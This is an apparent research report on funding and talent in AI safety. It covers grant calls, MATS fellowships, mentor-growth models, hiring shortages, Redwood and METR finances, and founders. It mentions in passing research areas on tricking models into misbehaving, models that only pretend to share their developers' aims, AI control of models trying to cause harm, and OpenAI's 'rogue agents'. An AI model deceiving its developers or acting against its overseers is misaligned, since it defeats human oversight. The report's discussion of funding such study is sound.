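Subtracting the amount granted from the amount requested in good proposals reveals unmet need only if the funder runs out of money before it runs out of good proposals. The Future Fund was prepared to spend up to $1 billion, so it had no financial reason to refuse a proposal that met its bar. Its call therefore gives a minimum estimate of roughly zero for the additional money that proposals meeting that bar could have used.

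A donor with a lower bar could have found much more to fund in the same applications. The fund's first reviewers gave 20% of them, about 340, at least six points out of ten, and the fund paid for 18% of those, or about 61. If the other 280 or so had asked for as much as the average winner, funding them would have cost about $110 million. Perhaps $20 million of that would have gone to AI, based on AI's share of the call's awards.

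Open calls also miss a lot of work. Between late February and mid-June, the FTX Future Fund made about $20 million of AI grants, only $5 million of which came through its open call. Regrantors found four times as many AI projects to fund as the call did, at twice the total cost. Their standards may have been a little lower, but the fund's staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of all regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. An estimate of the need for AI funding based only on the call would have missed most of the AI work the fund chose to support.

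The call funded one application in 25, and odds that low discourage people from applying. If applicants judged their chances by that average, spending a week on an application made sense only if the grant was worth at least 25 weeks of their time. Good candidates with demanding jobs are the most likely to decide against applying. Outsiders also need time to hear about a call and work out an idea. One reader of the June review said three weeks was very little for someone with a full-time job and no links to the movement, and another had learned of the fund only in mid-April. The short deadline may partly explain the shortage of new founders.

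Other errors make the floor look too high. The staff found that many applicants had "shoehorned" their projects into the fund's areas of interest. Some applicants ask for more than they need, and some send the same proposal to several funders, so adding up the results of different calls counts it more than once. The staff later wanted to use their forms to ask applicants what other money they had or were seeking.

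Reviewers' mistakes also push the estimate up, even if reviewers are as likely to reject a good proposal as to pass a bad one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 50 of the proposals meet the bar, and reviewers judge each proposal correctly nine times out of ten. They will pass 45 of the good proposals and 95 of the 950 others. The total of 140 is nearly three times the true number, because there are so many more weak proposals to misjudge. Applicants who tailor their proposals to the funder make the weak ones harder to spot, which increases the overestimate.

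A funder could check whether it should have funded more proposals by following up on the ones it narrowly rejected. One reader suggested that the Future Fund wait a few years and then compare projects just above its cut-off with projects just below it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Two proposals with nearly the same score should be about equally promising, so a later difference between them is mostly due to the grant. If the funded projects had achieved a lot more, that would be good evidence that the fund should have gone further down its list. The comparison would take years, though, and reviewers would need a better way of judging research quality than their original scores.

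### The calls of 2025

Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety research in early 2025, planning to spend roughly $40 million over five months and more if the applications were good enough. The call made applying much easier by starting with a 300-word expression of interest. It covered 21 research areas, from ways of tricking models into misbehaving to experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and encouraged people who had "barely thought about" these topics to apply. The short first stage and the encouragement to newcomers should both reduce the undercounting, but they should also bring in more weak applications to read.

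The $40 million was planned before anyone had applied, so it is weak evidence about the floor. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025 through all its channels, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. If the call paid out the planned amount, it supplied at most about a quarter of that total, and most of the money reached projects by other routes, as at the Future Fund. Coefficient Giving closed a similar call on AI governance in January 2026 to give staff more time to look for gaps themselves.

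The Alignment Project has published more of the numbers needed for an estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, runs it with money from governments, companies and charities. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and gave applicants six weeks to apply. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, they announced 60 awards. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

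The average award was therefore about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of the 60 projects. If nobody had added money and the reviewers had still endorsed all 60, the 27 left unfunded would have set a floor of about £12 million. This is a fairly convincing example of extra money paying for useful work, though the reviewers may have been more generous because they had more to give. The 41 shortlisted proposals that weren't funded would have cost about £18 million more at the same average. How much of that belongs in the floor depends on whether the reviewers thought those proposals were too weak or couldn't afford them.

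The Future Fund's call had led to only 15 AI awards, worth $5 million. The Alignment Project made four times as many awards, worth several times as much in total, and funded only alignment research. The field had grown a lot in between, but the two calls also differed in length, publicity and standards. Many of the new grantees came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One team is applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. These neighbouring fields are where a call is most likely to turn up ideas the existing field would never have had, but also where researchers can most easily describe work already under way as alignment research.

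In February, UK AISI promised to open applications for another round in the summer. By August it thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The evidence therefore still comes from only one round. Cancelling a promised round also makes the next estimate less reliable, because a professor who prepared a proposal for the summer has less reason to prepare one next time.

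### Harm from giving too fast

These calls show that offering more funding can bring in more projects, but some people in the field worry that a very large increase would make the projects worse.

Researchers may do whatever pleases funders. Nobody has a dependable measure of good alignment research, so grantmakers rely on signs such as a well-known adviser or a fashionable topic, and applicants learn to supply them. Kidd said that MATS tried from the start to understand and reproduce Open Philanthropy's decisions, partly by choosing mentors with help from the same experts Open Philanthropy consulted. Haimes thought this might be a warning sign. Kidd replied that MATS had made its own choices for at least two and a half years and that other funders had been more particular about what research it supported. The early approach may well have produced good choices, but it also meant that MATS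 was applying Open Philanthropy's taste.

The reply to this fear is that scarce funding has the same effect. Applicants learn from each rejection to guess what funders want, and less money means more rejections. A researcher who depends on yearly grants has good reason to write papers that will impress the next funder and to put off writing the textbook that the field needs. If everyone had a guaranteed income, no researcher would have to please a grantmaker.

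That is right if the number of applicants stays the same, but more money attracts more applicants. While NIH's budget doubled, the number of applications it rejected each year rose by almost half. A donor who wants researchers to feel less pressure would do better to give proven people several years of secure funding and to support grantmakers who disagree with one another. Supporting such grantmakers may be difficult, since Kidd says that funders who look for good projects Coefficient Giving passed over find very few. But he also thinks some deserving work goes unfunded, particularly when its founders lack the right references.

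Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people, but applicants may be tempted to court them. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private. When a reader of its review asked for a list, others objected that applicants would study a regrantor's writing and design a project to match. One feared that every new acquaintance would seem to be after money. However, secrecy favours people who already know the regrantors.

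Speed can also lead to careless checking. Working ten hours a day for the two weeks they allowed themselves, the Future Fund's four staff would have had 20 minutes for each application. They had outside help and could reject most applications quickly, but a reader had warned at the launch that a small team in a hurry would rely on applicants' reputations. The fund also paid regrantors partly by the volume of grants they made, which gave them an incentive to approve more. It tried to offset this by also rewarding the quality of their grants, judged in part by whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself.

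But funders can lose good people by taking too long. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm's offer, whereas a five-month review would have lost him.

Funders can decide most grants quickly and still review most of their spending carefully, because a small share of grants accounts for most of the money. Of the Future Fund's 262 grants, the 41 worth $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the $132 million total. The 119 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million, so wasting all of them would have cost less than wasting one average grant from the larger group. Small grants still need a quick check for harm, since a cheap project can help someone build a dangerous system. The fund did screen for this.

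Easy money may attract people who care little about the problem. Some in the field answer that a funder who never gets cheated is being too cautious, and that most poor projects do no harm because everybody ignores them. They also argue that requiring grantees to take a pay cut would keep most opportunists away, since a programmer who wants an easy living can earn more at a badly run software company. The pay argument is persuasive for outright fraud but less so for sincere, mediocre researchers, who may be glad to accept less. Without a good measure of quality, the field also can't be relied on to ignore their work, and other researchers may spend months building on it.

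Rapid giving can also push up pay, as it did for American physicists in the 1980s, but the field can still grow. If a donor doubles a field's budget and pay rises by 30%, the field can employ 54% more people. Higher pay may also attract researchers who would otherwise work on making AI systems more powerful. But a donor can't offer both low salaries to deter opportunists and high salaries to recruit engineers from AI companies for the same posts. Offering modest stipends to newcomers and competitive salaries to people with a record of good work would partly achieve both aims.

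## MATS and the training of new researchers

MATS already gives newcomers modest stipends and has them work under researchers with a good track record. It also publishes more about its admissions than most such programmes, so its figures are useful for estimating how quickly money can produce researchers.

### From application to job

People who wanted to join MATS in summer 2026 filled in a form between mid-December and mid-January. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest on research, engineering and soft skills. The best then applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed promising applicants and ranked those they wanted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 went on to choose mentors, 189 were ranked by a mentor and 126 received offers.

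The fellows spent 12 weeks doing research full-time, mostly in Berkeley or London. Each could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, research managers also meet most fellows weekly and help when a project gets stuck. About three-quarters of fellows usually stay for another 6 to 12 months. Someone who applied in January 2026 and takes the extension will finish between March and September 2027, so a donor who pays for an extra place waits well over a year for the result.

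The places are cheap compared with current AI safety budgets. MATS offered each summer fellow $15,000 for living costs and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December, had about $30,000 per fellow for ten weeks. The winter 2027 cohort will have up to about $60,000 for each technical fellow, mostly because MATS has raised the computing budget. If the extension costs as much per month as the summer programme, the average summer fellow costs $70,000 to $115,000 over both phases, excluding housing and staff. A cohort of 120 would cost $9 million to $14 million, at most about 4% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

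The table combines MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* with its pages on individual cohorts, including *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*. The summer 2023 row comes from Longterm Wiki.

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | no figure | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | no figure | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
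| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | no figure | no figure | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 80 (planned) | no figure | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | no figure | no figure | |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 1.2 |

The jump in applications in 2026 may be partly an illusion. MATS took about 4.3% of those who began an application for summer 2025, which implies that nearly 2,300 people began one and about 1,450 completed every stage. The 2026 figure seems to count everyone who completed the first form. Rejected people also reapply, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

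MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported 78% from an earlier survey, but only 46% of alumni answered it, and those who had left the field had less reason to reply.

"Working in AI safety" can also mean several things. In December 2024, MATS followed up with its spring 2024 extension fellows and classed 61% as working full-time on AI safety. But 33% were doing independent research and 22% were taking a PhD. Only 6% worked at a technical safety organisation, and 17% had found no work. At least in 2024, the programme had produced researchers faster than organisations were hiring them.

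### What limits the size of a cohort

MATS has had plenty of willing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS had about 80 places. For summer 2025, 115 offered and MATS used 57. MATS chooses mentors by asking experts which research looks most valuable, so it could have accepted more immediately by lowering its standard.

Mentors also differ greatly in how many people they can take. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, while many of the newer mentors share a single project with colleagues. This is one reason to be careful with the falling number of fellows per mentor in the table, since a hundred mentors in 2026 don't provide 14 times as many hours of supervision as seven did in 2022.

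MATS also had more good applicants than places. Admitting the 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS put on the waiting list would have increased the summer 2026 cohort by half. Their stipends and computing would have cost $1.7 million, or perhaps $4 million to $7 million with extensions. This very small sum is a reasonable minimum for how much more money this one programme could use.

Whether MATS could admit people much further down its list depends on how well it can tell applicants apart. MATS (2026) compared applications with the marks mentors later gave fellows, and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in marks, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. However, MATS has marks only for people it admitted, and someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had other strengths, which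 weakens the correlation. The results therefore don't show that admission is close to a lottery or that the rejected applicants were just as good. They are better evidence about people near the cut-off than about the other 2,000.

Mentors' average marks for MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which suggests that growth hasn't lowered quality much. One critic strongly disagrees, saying that half the fellows can hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival by the end of the programme. MATS rejects this, but accepts that more of its mentors now prioritise skill at running experiments over a grasp of strategy. The marks can't settle the disagreement because mentors give them for the skills they were already looking for.

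*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year. Many programmes accept under 3% of applicants and still leave places empty. This may be partly because the same strong candidates apply to several programmes and can take only one place. The review suggests that programmes share the names of people they nearly accepted, which would cost almost nothing.

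The number of jobs available after a fellowship seems to be a tighter limit. If 80% of this year's fellows went on to work in the field, its full-time staff of 1,100 to 1,400 would more than double in a year. Some people complete two fellowships, so the number of newcomers is lower, but existing organisations still seem unlikely to hire nearly that many.

### How fast mentors can multiply

Ryan Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that the field could fairly easily train or hire people to carry out research but was short of people who could lead it. If those leaders come from training programmes, the programmes' growth depends on their own graduates.

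Suppose 100 mentors each train two people a year, and 10% of those people become mentors four years later. The 200 people trained in the first year then supply 20 new mentors in the fifth. In general,

mentors this year = mentors last year + (trainees per mentor × share who become mentors × mentors when those trainees started)

The number of mentors stays at 100 for four years, then reaches 120 in year five and 232 in year ten. By the end of year ten, mentors have trained about 2,900 people. The next table shows the number of mentors in year ten for different lags and shares, with the long-run growth rate in brackets.

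| Years until a trainee can mentor | 5% become mentors | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 203 (9%) | 361 (17%) | 897 (31%) |
| 4 | 163 (8%) | 232 (14%) | 388 (22%) |
| 6 | 140 (7%) | 180 (12%) | 260 (18%) |

A short lag matters most when many trainees go on to mentor. Cutting the lag from six years to two raises the year-ten figure by less than half if one in 20 trainees becomes a mentor, but more than triples it if one in five does.

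None of these combinations comes near the 50% annual growth in the worked example at the start of this report. With a four-year lag, 84% of trainees would have to become mentors to sustain that rate, and even with a two-year lag, 38% would.

The number of MATS mentors rose from seven to 100 in four years, or about 94% a year. Its own graduates can't have supplied most of them, because the first four programmes had only about 157 alumni, and well over half would have had to become mentors by 2026. MATS mainly drew on researchers who already worked at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. A programme can grow very quickly while such a supply lasts, and the surplus of would-be mentors in 2025 shows that it had not run out. BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* reports that MATS hopes to grow tenfold again. That would mean finding another 900 mentors or giving each one far more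 fellows.

Donors can improve the numbers in the table, within limits. Paying for research managers lets a mentor take on more fellows, and several years of secure funding might persuade more graduates to build their own teams. Letting people supervise others sooner shortens the lag, but a mentor with two years' experience may have less to teach.

### Why employers can't hire

Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit with 35 staff that measures what AI models can do. Barnes told Business Insider that METR should be many times larger and can raise the money, but can't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000 (the interview is retold in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). This shortage seems odd when a programme that trains researchers turns away 94% of its applicants.

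The most common explanation is a lack of senior people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and many said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Once those places are full, an organisation has to hire people who need almost no supervision. It may then turn away bright juniors while it spends a year looking for one more senior researcher.

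Job advertisements fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations in June. About 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title. But organisations also hire juniors straight from fellowships without advertising, so the count may make entry look harder than it is.

Many newcomers also have the wrong skills for the vacancies. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) lists the people employers found hardest to get: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. MATS made 107 of its 126 summer offers to people who had chosen its experimental research track, and only 17 to people who had chosen policy and strategy (applicants could choose more than one). *Talent Constraints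 in AI Safety* notes that nearly half the AI company vacancies on one specialist job board asked for information security skills, which very few programmes teach. Donors can help reduce this sort of shortage fairly quickly, because experienced security engineers and policy staff already work outside the field.

Poor recruiting may account for some of the rest. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that people who hire for these organisations often have no training in hiring, can't say what a good candidate looks like, and so fall back on people they already know. Employers interviewed by MATS also trusted a reference from a respected colleague more than interviews or publications, which is reasonable because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. Some suggested four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship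 does, but would sacrifice most of the research.

A shortage of money for jobs was probably a large part of the problem in 2024, when so many MATS graduates were working independently. That explanation is less convincing now, because METR has money and vacancies, and the people MATS interviewed said the supervision problem arose even where there was funding. A few large organisations, though, had headcount limits that stopped them from hiring people they could have used.

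The shortage of senior people seems to explain the most. Still, nearly all the evidence comes from employers with high standards and from MATS, which raises money to fix the shortage it describes. Nobody has tested what would happen if a well-run organisation hired 20 of the people it would normally reject.

The employers MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years AI would leave them needing fewer juniors to write code and run experiments, and more people with the judgement to choose research questions and check what AI systems produce. Experienced engineers already got much more out of AI tools than beginners, who tended to accept bad code. If that continues, donors who simply fund more places could be paying to train people for work that is disappearing.

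### Competition from AI companies and the government's losses

The richest nonprofits can match the companies on salary, if not on shares. One METR advertisement offers researchers $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional people. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) lists top salaries of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team and $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst who enforces its safety rules. Neither is a research post. Google and Meta also add bonuses and shares to the salaries the article lists for them.

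The pay gap is wider for trainees. Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week, about three times MATS's summer stipend, though MATS also covers housing and meals. Over 40% of the fellowship's first cohort took full-time jobs at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

There is no dependable figure for the share of MATS fellows who go on to work at leading AI companies. In its 2025 survey, MATS listed 100% of respondents from one cohort at AI safety organisations and 87% at leading AI companies, so it must have counted many people in both groups. The work they do at these companies matters more than how many join. Among roughly 650 current and past fellows of nine programmes, about 30 (4.5%) had jobs at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. MATS found three early alumni working to make AI more capable, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining, the stage at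 which a model acquires most of its abilities.

A MATS graduate who joins a company's safety team still contributes to the field. Some work, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests without becoming less useful, is possible only inside a company. Company researchers also supply many of MATS's mentors. But the field's growth slows when experienced people stop teaching. In the worked example, with a four-year lag and 10% of trainees becoming mentors, losing one mentor in ten each year would reduce long-run growth from 14% to about 6.5%.

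Researchers who join AI companies may keep doing good research, but they can no longer do work that has to be independent of those companies. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and with them the expertise society needs to govern AI. A bill in Massachusetts would require outside experts to assess the most serious risks from companies' models roughly every four months, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system.

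Governments have the same difficulty. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the AI safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere have had a hard time keeping staff. Those who leave are harder to replace because some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Berger sees nonprofits such as Redwood Research as places where people can build up expertise until regulators are ready to hire them. That would help governments recruit staff, but they would still need a way to keep them.

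## Founders and managers of AI safety organisations

The nonprofits that Berger hopes will train future regulators are very small. METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, four years after Beth Barnes left OpenAI and started it. Redwood Research employed 38 people in 2022 but had about three on its payroll two years later. Lack of money did little to hold either organisation back.

### Redwood and METR year by year

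Redwood began with far more money than it could use. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a collection of the laboratory's tax filings, gives these figures in millions of dollars:

| Year | Income | Spending | Salaries | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 11.6 |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

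Redwood's spending grew more than fivefold in 2022. According to Intellispect, a database of nonprofit filings, Redwood was then studying the inner workings of AI models and training them on inputs designed to make them fail. It also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people with similar aims, and its rent and office costs came to $3.3 million that year. Redwood's spending later fell, probably in part because some costs moved to Constellation, which is now a separate organisation.

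But the research team shrank too. Four of the best-paid technical staff left between June and November 2023. In 2024 three people earned nearly all of the payroll, and one of them left in July. Redwood could have afforded more staff, since it took in $10 million in 2023 and still had $8.3 million at the end of the year. Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) mentions that Redwood had wanted to grow fairly quickly and then decided to scale down. Hobbhahn, who had just founded the safety group Apollo Research, gives no reason. Redwood may have shrunk because of poor management, disappointing research or a preference for a small team, and a tax filing would look the same in each case.

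Redwood did well after it shrank. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, more than 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. The grant was for work on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Redwood's description of its 2022 research mentions neither topic. If Redwood had kept growing in 2023, it might have put many more people on its older projects.

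METR has grown more steadily. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first very large grant, about $17 million from a group of donors. METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It had about 20 people according to a careers page online in June 2025, so its staff grew by up to 75% in a little over a year. By the spring of 2026 METR had three main streams of research, and according to a METR job advertisement, its director of operations managed about five people. If each research stream has a leader, METR has one layer of management between Barnes and everyone else.

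METR has been trying hard to grow faster. In mid-2025 it offered research engineers and scientists below senior level $158,000 to $276,000. In August 2026 it advertised a job as *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* with pay starting at $286,000, though the two jobs may not be at the same level. METR also recruits from other AI safety organisations. In November its staff page listed Ryan Greenblatt, who had been Redwood's chief scientist that summer, and Ajeya Cotra, a former member of Redwood's board. Such hires can help METR without adding anyone to the field.

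METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks recruitment would be easier if governments or the industry set clear rules for outside assessment. More people might then leave AI companies for METR, even though it offers no shares, 金融界 reports. This is plausible because assessing AI companies is a more attractive job when they can't ignore the findings. If Painter is right, part of the apparent shortage of people comes from the weak legal position of the organisations trying to hire them.

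### From 20 people to 200

A manager has to agree priorities with each person, read their work and help when they get stuck. Suppose one manager can do this properly for six people. A group of 20 then needs a chief executive and three team managers for the other 16. A group of 200 needs a chief executive, five directors, 28 team managers and 166 other staff.

The number of managers rises from four to 34, and the five directors do a job that didn't exist in the smaller group. They manage other managers, so they have to judge most research from someone else's account of it. A researcher who is very good at leading a team of six may be bad at this.

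Promoting people from inside takes time. If growth has been steady and nobody leaves, the number of people with a given number of years' experience in the group is simply its size that many years ago:

experienced staff = staff today ÷ (1 + growth rate)^years of experience

Suppose people need four years in the group before they can manage others, and one in five people with that much experience is good at it. The table shows where the 34 managers would have to come from.

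| Annual growth | Years from 20 to 200 | Staff with four years' experience | Managers from inside | Managers from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 | 70 | 14 | 20 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 31 | 6 | 28 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 13 | 3 | 31 |

Even at 30% growth a year, the group has to hire more managers than it can promote. If people were ready to manage after two years instead of four, a group growing at 60% would still need 18 managers from outside. Letting each manager supervise ten people would reduce the total from 34 to 21, but staff would get less attention, which matters most when many of them are new.

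Paying for all this is comparatively easy. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out two possible budgets for a small research nonprofit: $4.1 million for about 13 staff, or $5.1 million for 16. Both come to about $320,000 per person a year. At that rate, a group of 200 would cost $64 million a year, plus any heavy computing. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 alone would pay for five such groups for a year.

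Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) puts the growth of AI companies at a factor of two to three a year. These companies can hire experienced managers from the whole technology industry and offer them shares. A safety organisation that wants every manager to know the field has to find them among little more than a thousand people, most of whom have never run anything large. Relaxing that requirement for some posts may be the quickest way to grow.

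### The case for more founders

Donors can also fund new organisations instead of expanding existing ones. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that the field has too few founders because it gives them too little credit. Researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers and shared offices than founders do. The people most worried about AI also tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, which is the wrong temperament for starting companies. Grantmakers have made the shortage worse by discouraging young organisations from growing quickly.

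Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by about 50% a year, while the number of AI safety researchers was growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be six times its present size in eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%.

The gap between those growth rates is good evidence that something is holding back employment. It doesn't show that the shortage is of founders, because a shortage of managers or senior researchers would produce the same gap. Kidd admits to an obvious conflict of interest and calls much of the essay "hot takes".

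Kidd also observes that many successful founders, including Barnes, Hobbhahn and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, spend much of their time on research. Kidd takes this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige over building things. A critic disagreed, arguing that the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and came to understand the problem well while running them. Another researcher struggled to think of a successful group without at least one very experienced co-founder, though someone else asked whether Apollo had one at the start. The list of successful founders can't show whether doing research makes someone a better founder, because a field that mostly funds researchers will mostly produce founders who do research.

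Understanding research probably still matters more for founders in AI safety than in business. A start-up with a useless product eventually runs out of customers, but a safety nonprofit can carry on useless research for years if its funders like it, so it matters a lot whether the founder notices the problem. Kidd agrees that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but doesn't think this requires publishing original research. A founder with a business background could perhaps manage by working with an experienced researcher who has enough authority to change the organisation's direction.

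Founders can also do harm. Kidd values them because each one can recruit and train many others, but that also multiplies the effect of a bad choice. Someone who helped run recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the workshops' clearest effect on any participant's career was to send one to OpenAI to make its models more capable. Kidd's critic expects many new founders to end up building and selling practice tasks that the big companies use to train AI models. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups from the field, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable.

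Those numbers suggest that founders seldom do harm, but they are less reassuring about how much harm one founder could do. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant in its early days, and OpenAI became one of the main drivers of AI progress. Someone who thinks that was a disaster could reasonably think it outweighs the good done by dozens of small nonprofits. This suggests that funders should look closely at what a new group could become, particularly if it plans to train powerful models or sell to the companies that do. The OpenAI example is a weak argument against funding groups that do policy analysis or run conferences.

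### Hobbhahn's starter grants

Hobbhahn made a similar case two years before Kidd, based on people being turned away. From his own hiring and conversations with other employers, he guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the higher covers people who would need up to six months and good mentoring. He had no systematic method and admitted that he was biased because he had just started an organisation.

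Hobbhahn proposed that funders offer a standard starter grant. A group of up to five people would get $100,000 to $300,000 each to do research for about a year, even if they were fairly junior and had only a reasonable plan. They could begin by repeating or extending other people's work and develop their own ideas later. He thought little would be lost if more than half of these groups failed, because most of their members would otherwise have been unable to work in the field, and they could take what they had learned to another organisation.

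This is a strong argument for funding people who have no other way into the field, but a much weaker one for funding senior researchers. In the worked example, somebody who could manage a team of six at an established laboratory does not increase the number of supported researchers by leaving to lead a team of five. For the move to be worthwhile, the new group would have to do something the laboratory wouldn't, or grow larger than the team its founder gave up.

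Hobbhahn responds to the shortage of mentors by pointing out that all mentors were junior once, and that some newcomers already have management experience from other jobs. He also thought that many good mentors were stuck in large AI companies, where teaching newcomers isn't very attractive to them. New organisations would give both groups somewhere to teach. Money for this has become much easier to find since 2023, but employers still report a shortage of people who can supervise.

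### Generalists

Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that he wouldn't find people to handle operations, such as finance, hiring and offices, but he found plenty. By 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for newcomers to the field, were arguing that generalists were harder to find than researchers. They use "generalists" to mean programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff, heads of organisations and anyone else who can take charge of a wide range of projects.

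Their evidence comes from running programmes, hiring, and talking to about 30 senior people. Many organisations told them that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are qualified. They count about seven fellowships for work other than research, with some 300 places this year. The research fellowships have around seven times as many places.

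Their account is compatible with Hobbhahn's experience. An accountant or lawyer can do the job without knowing much about AI safety, but someone planning a conference or training programme needs to know the field well to choose the topics and people. However, employers who ask for general competence, commitment to the cause and detailed knowledge of AI safety rule out nearly everyone who has run a large programme elsewhere. How severe the shortage is therefore depends on how much a capable outsider could learn in the first six months, which nobody seems to have tested. Kairos and Constellation were also advertising a new programme for generalists when they made the claim.

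### Residencies, incubators and outside recruits

That programme, the Generator Residency, was due to take 15 to 30 people between June and August 2026. Residents spend the first few weeks writing project proposals and meeting people who work in the field. They then run a project with its own budget, such as a conference, a small grants programme or a recruitment service for laboratories. Some can continue for another three months, and a project that goes well can become a new organisation or join an existing one. The organisers hope most residents who want jobs will have full-time ones within a year of finishing, so the main result isn't due until summer 2027.

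Several incubators, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures, help people start organisations and can introduce them to possible partners, advisers and funders. Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch at least seven groups, among them Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. Kidd's critic was much more pessimistic about the seven and offered to bet on how outside judges would rate them after five years.

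Counting launches doesn't measure how much an incubator has added, because some of its founders would have gone ahead anyway. It would be fairer to compare its founders with the applicants it narrowly rejected. In one example from Kidd, MATS would probably have found it hard to grow without the connections provided by a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. If introductions are the main benefit, incubators should be most useful to founders who don't already know the funders.

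Recruiting from other industries may solve some of the management problem more cheaply. One manager, who is new to AI safety but spent 12 years building the operations of young nonprofits in other sectors, warns that researchers who found organisations often end up doing the administration themselves. They put off setting up a board and basic policies until a dispute or a funder forces them to. Each also becomes the only person who knows what everyone is doing. An experienced operations manager could prevent most of this without needing to judge the research. METR now lists seven operations staff, perhaps a fifth of its workforce.

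### Companies and charities

A founder who forms a company can raise money from investors as well as donors. Hobbhahn pointed out that there are many more investors than large donors, and that businesses will pay to understand what their AI models can and can't do. A company can also give its staff shares, which METR can't. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* argues that where founders can form a company, it can have more impact than a nonprofit because its capital is more predictable, it can recruit more easily and it can grow larger. It cites OpenAI, Apollo Research and Edison Scientific, which all started as nonprofits and became companies.

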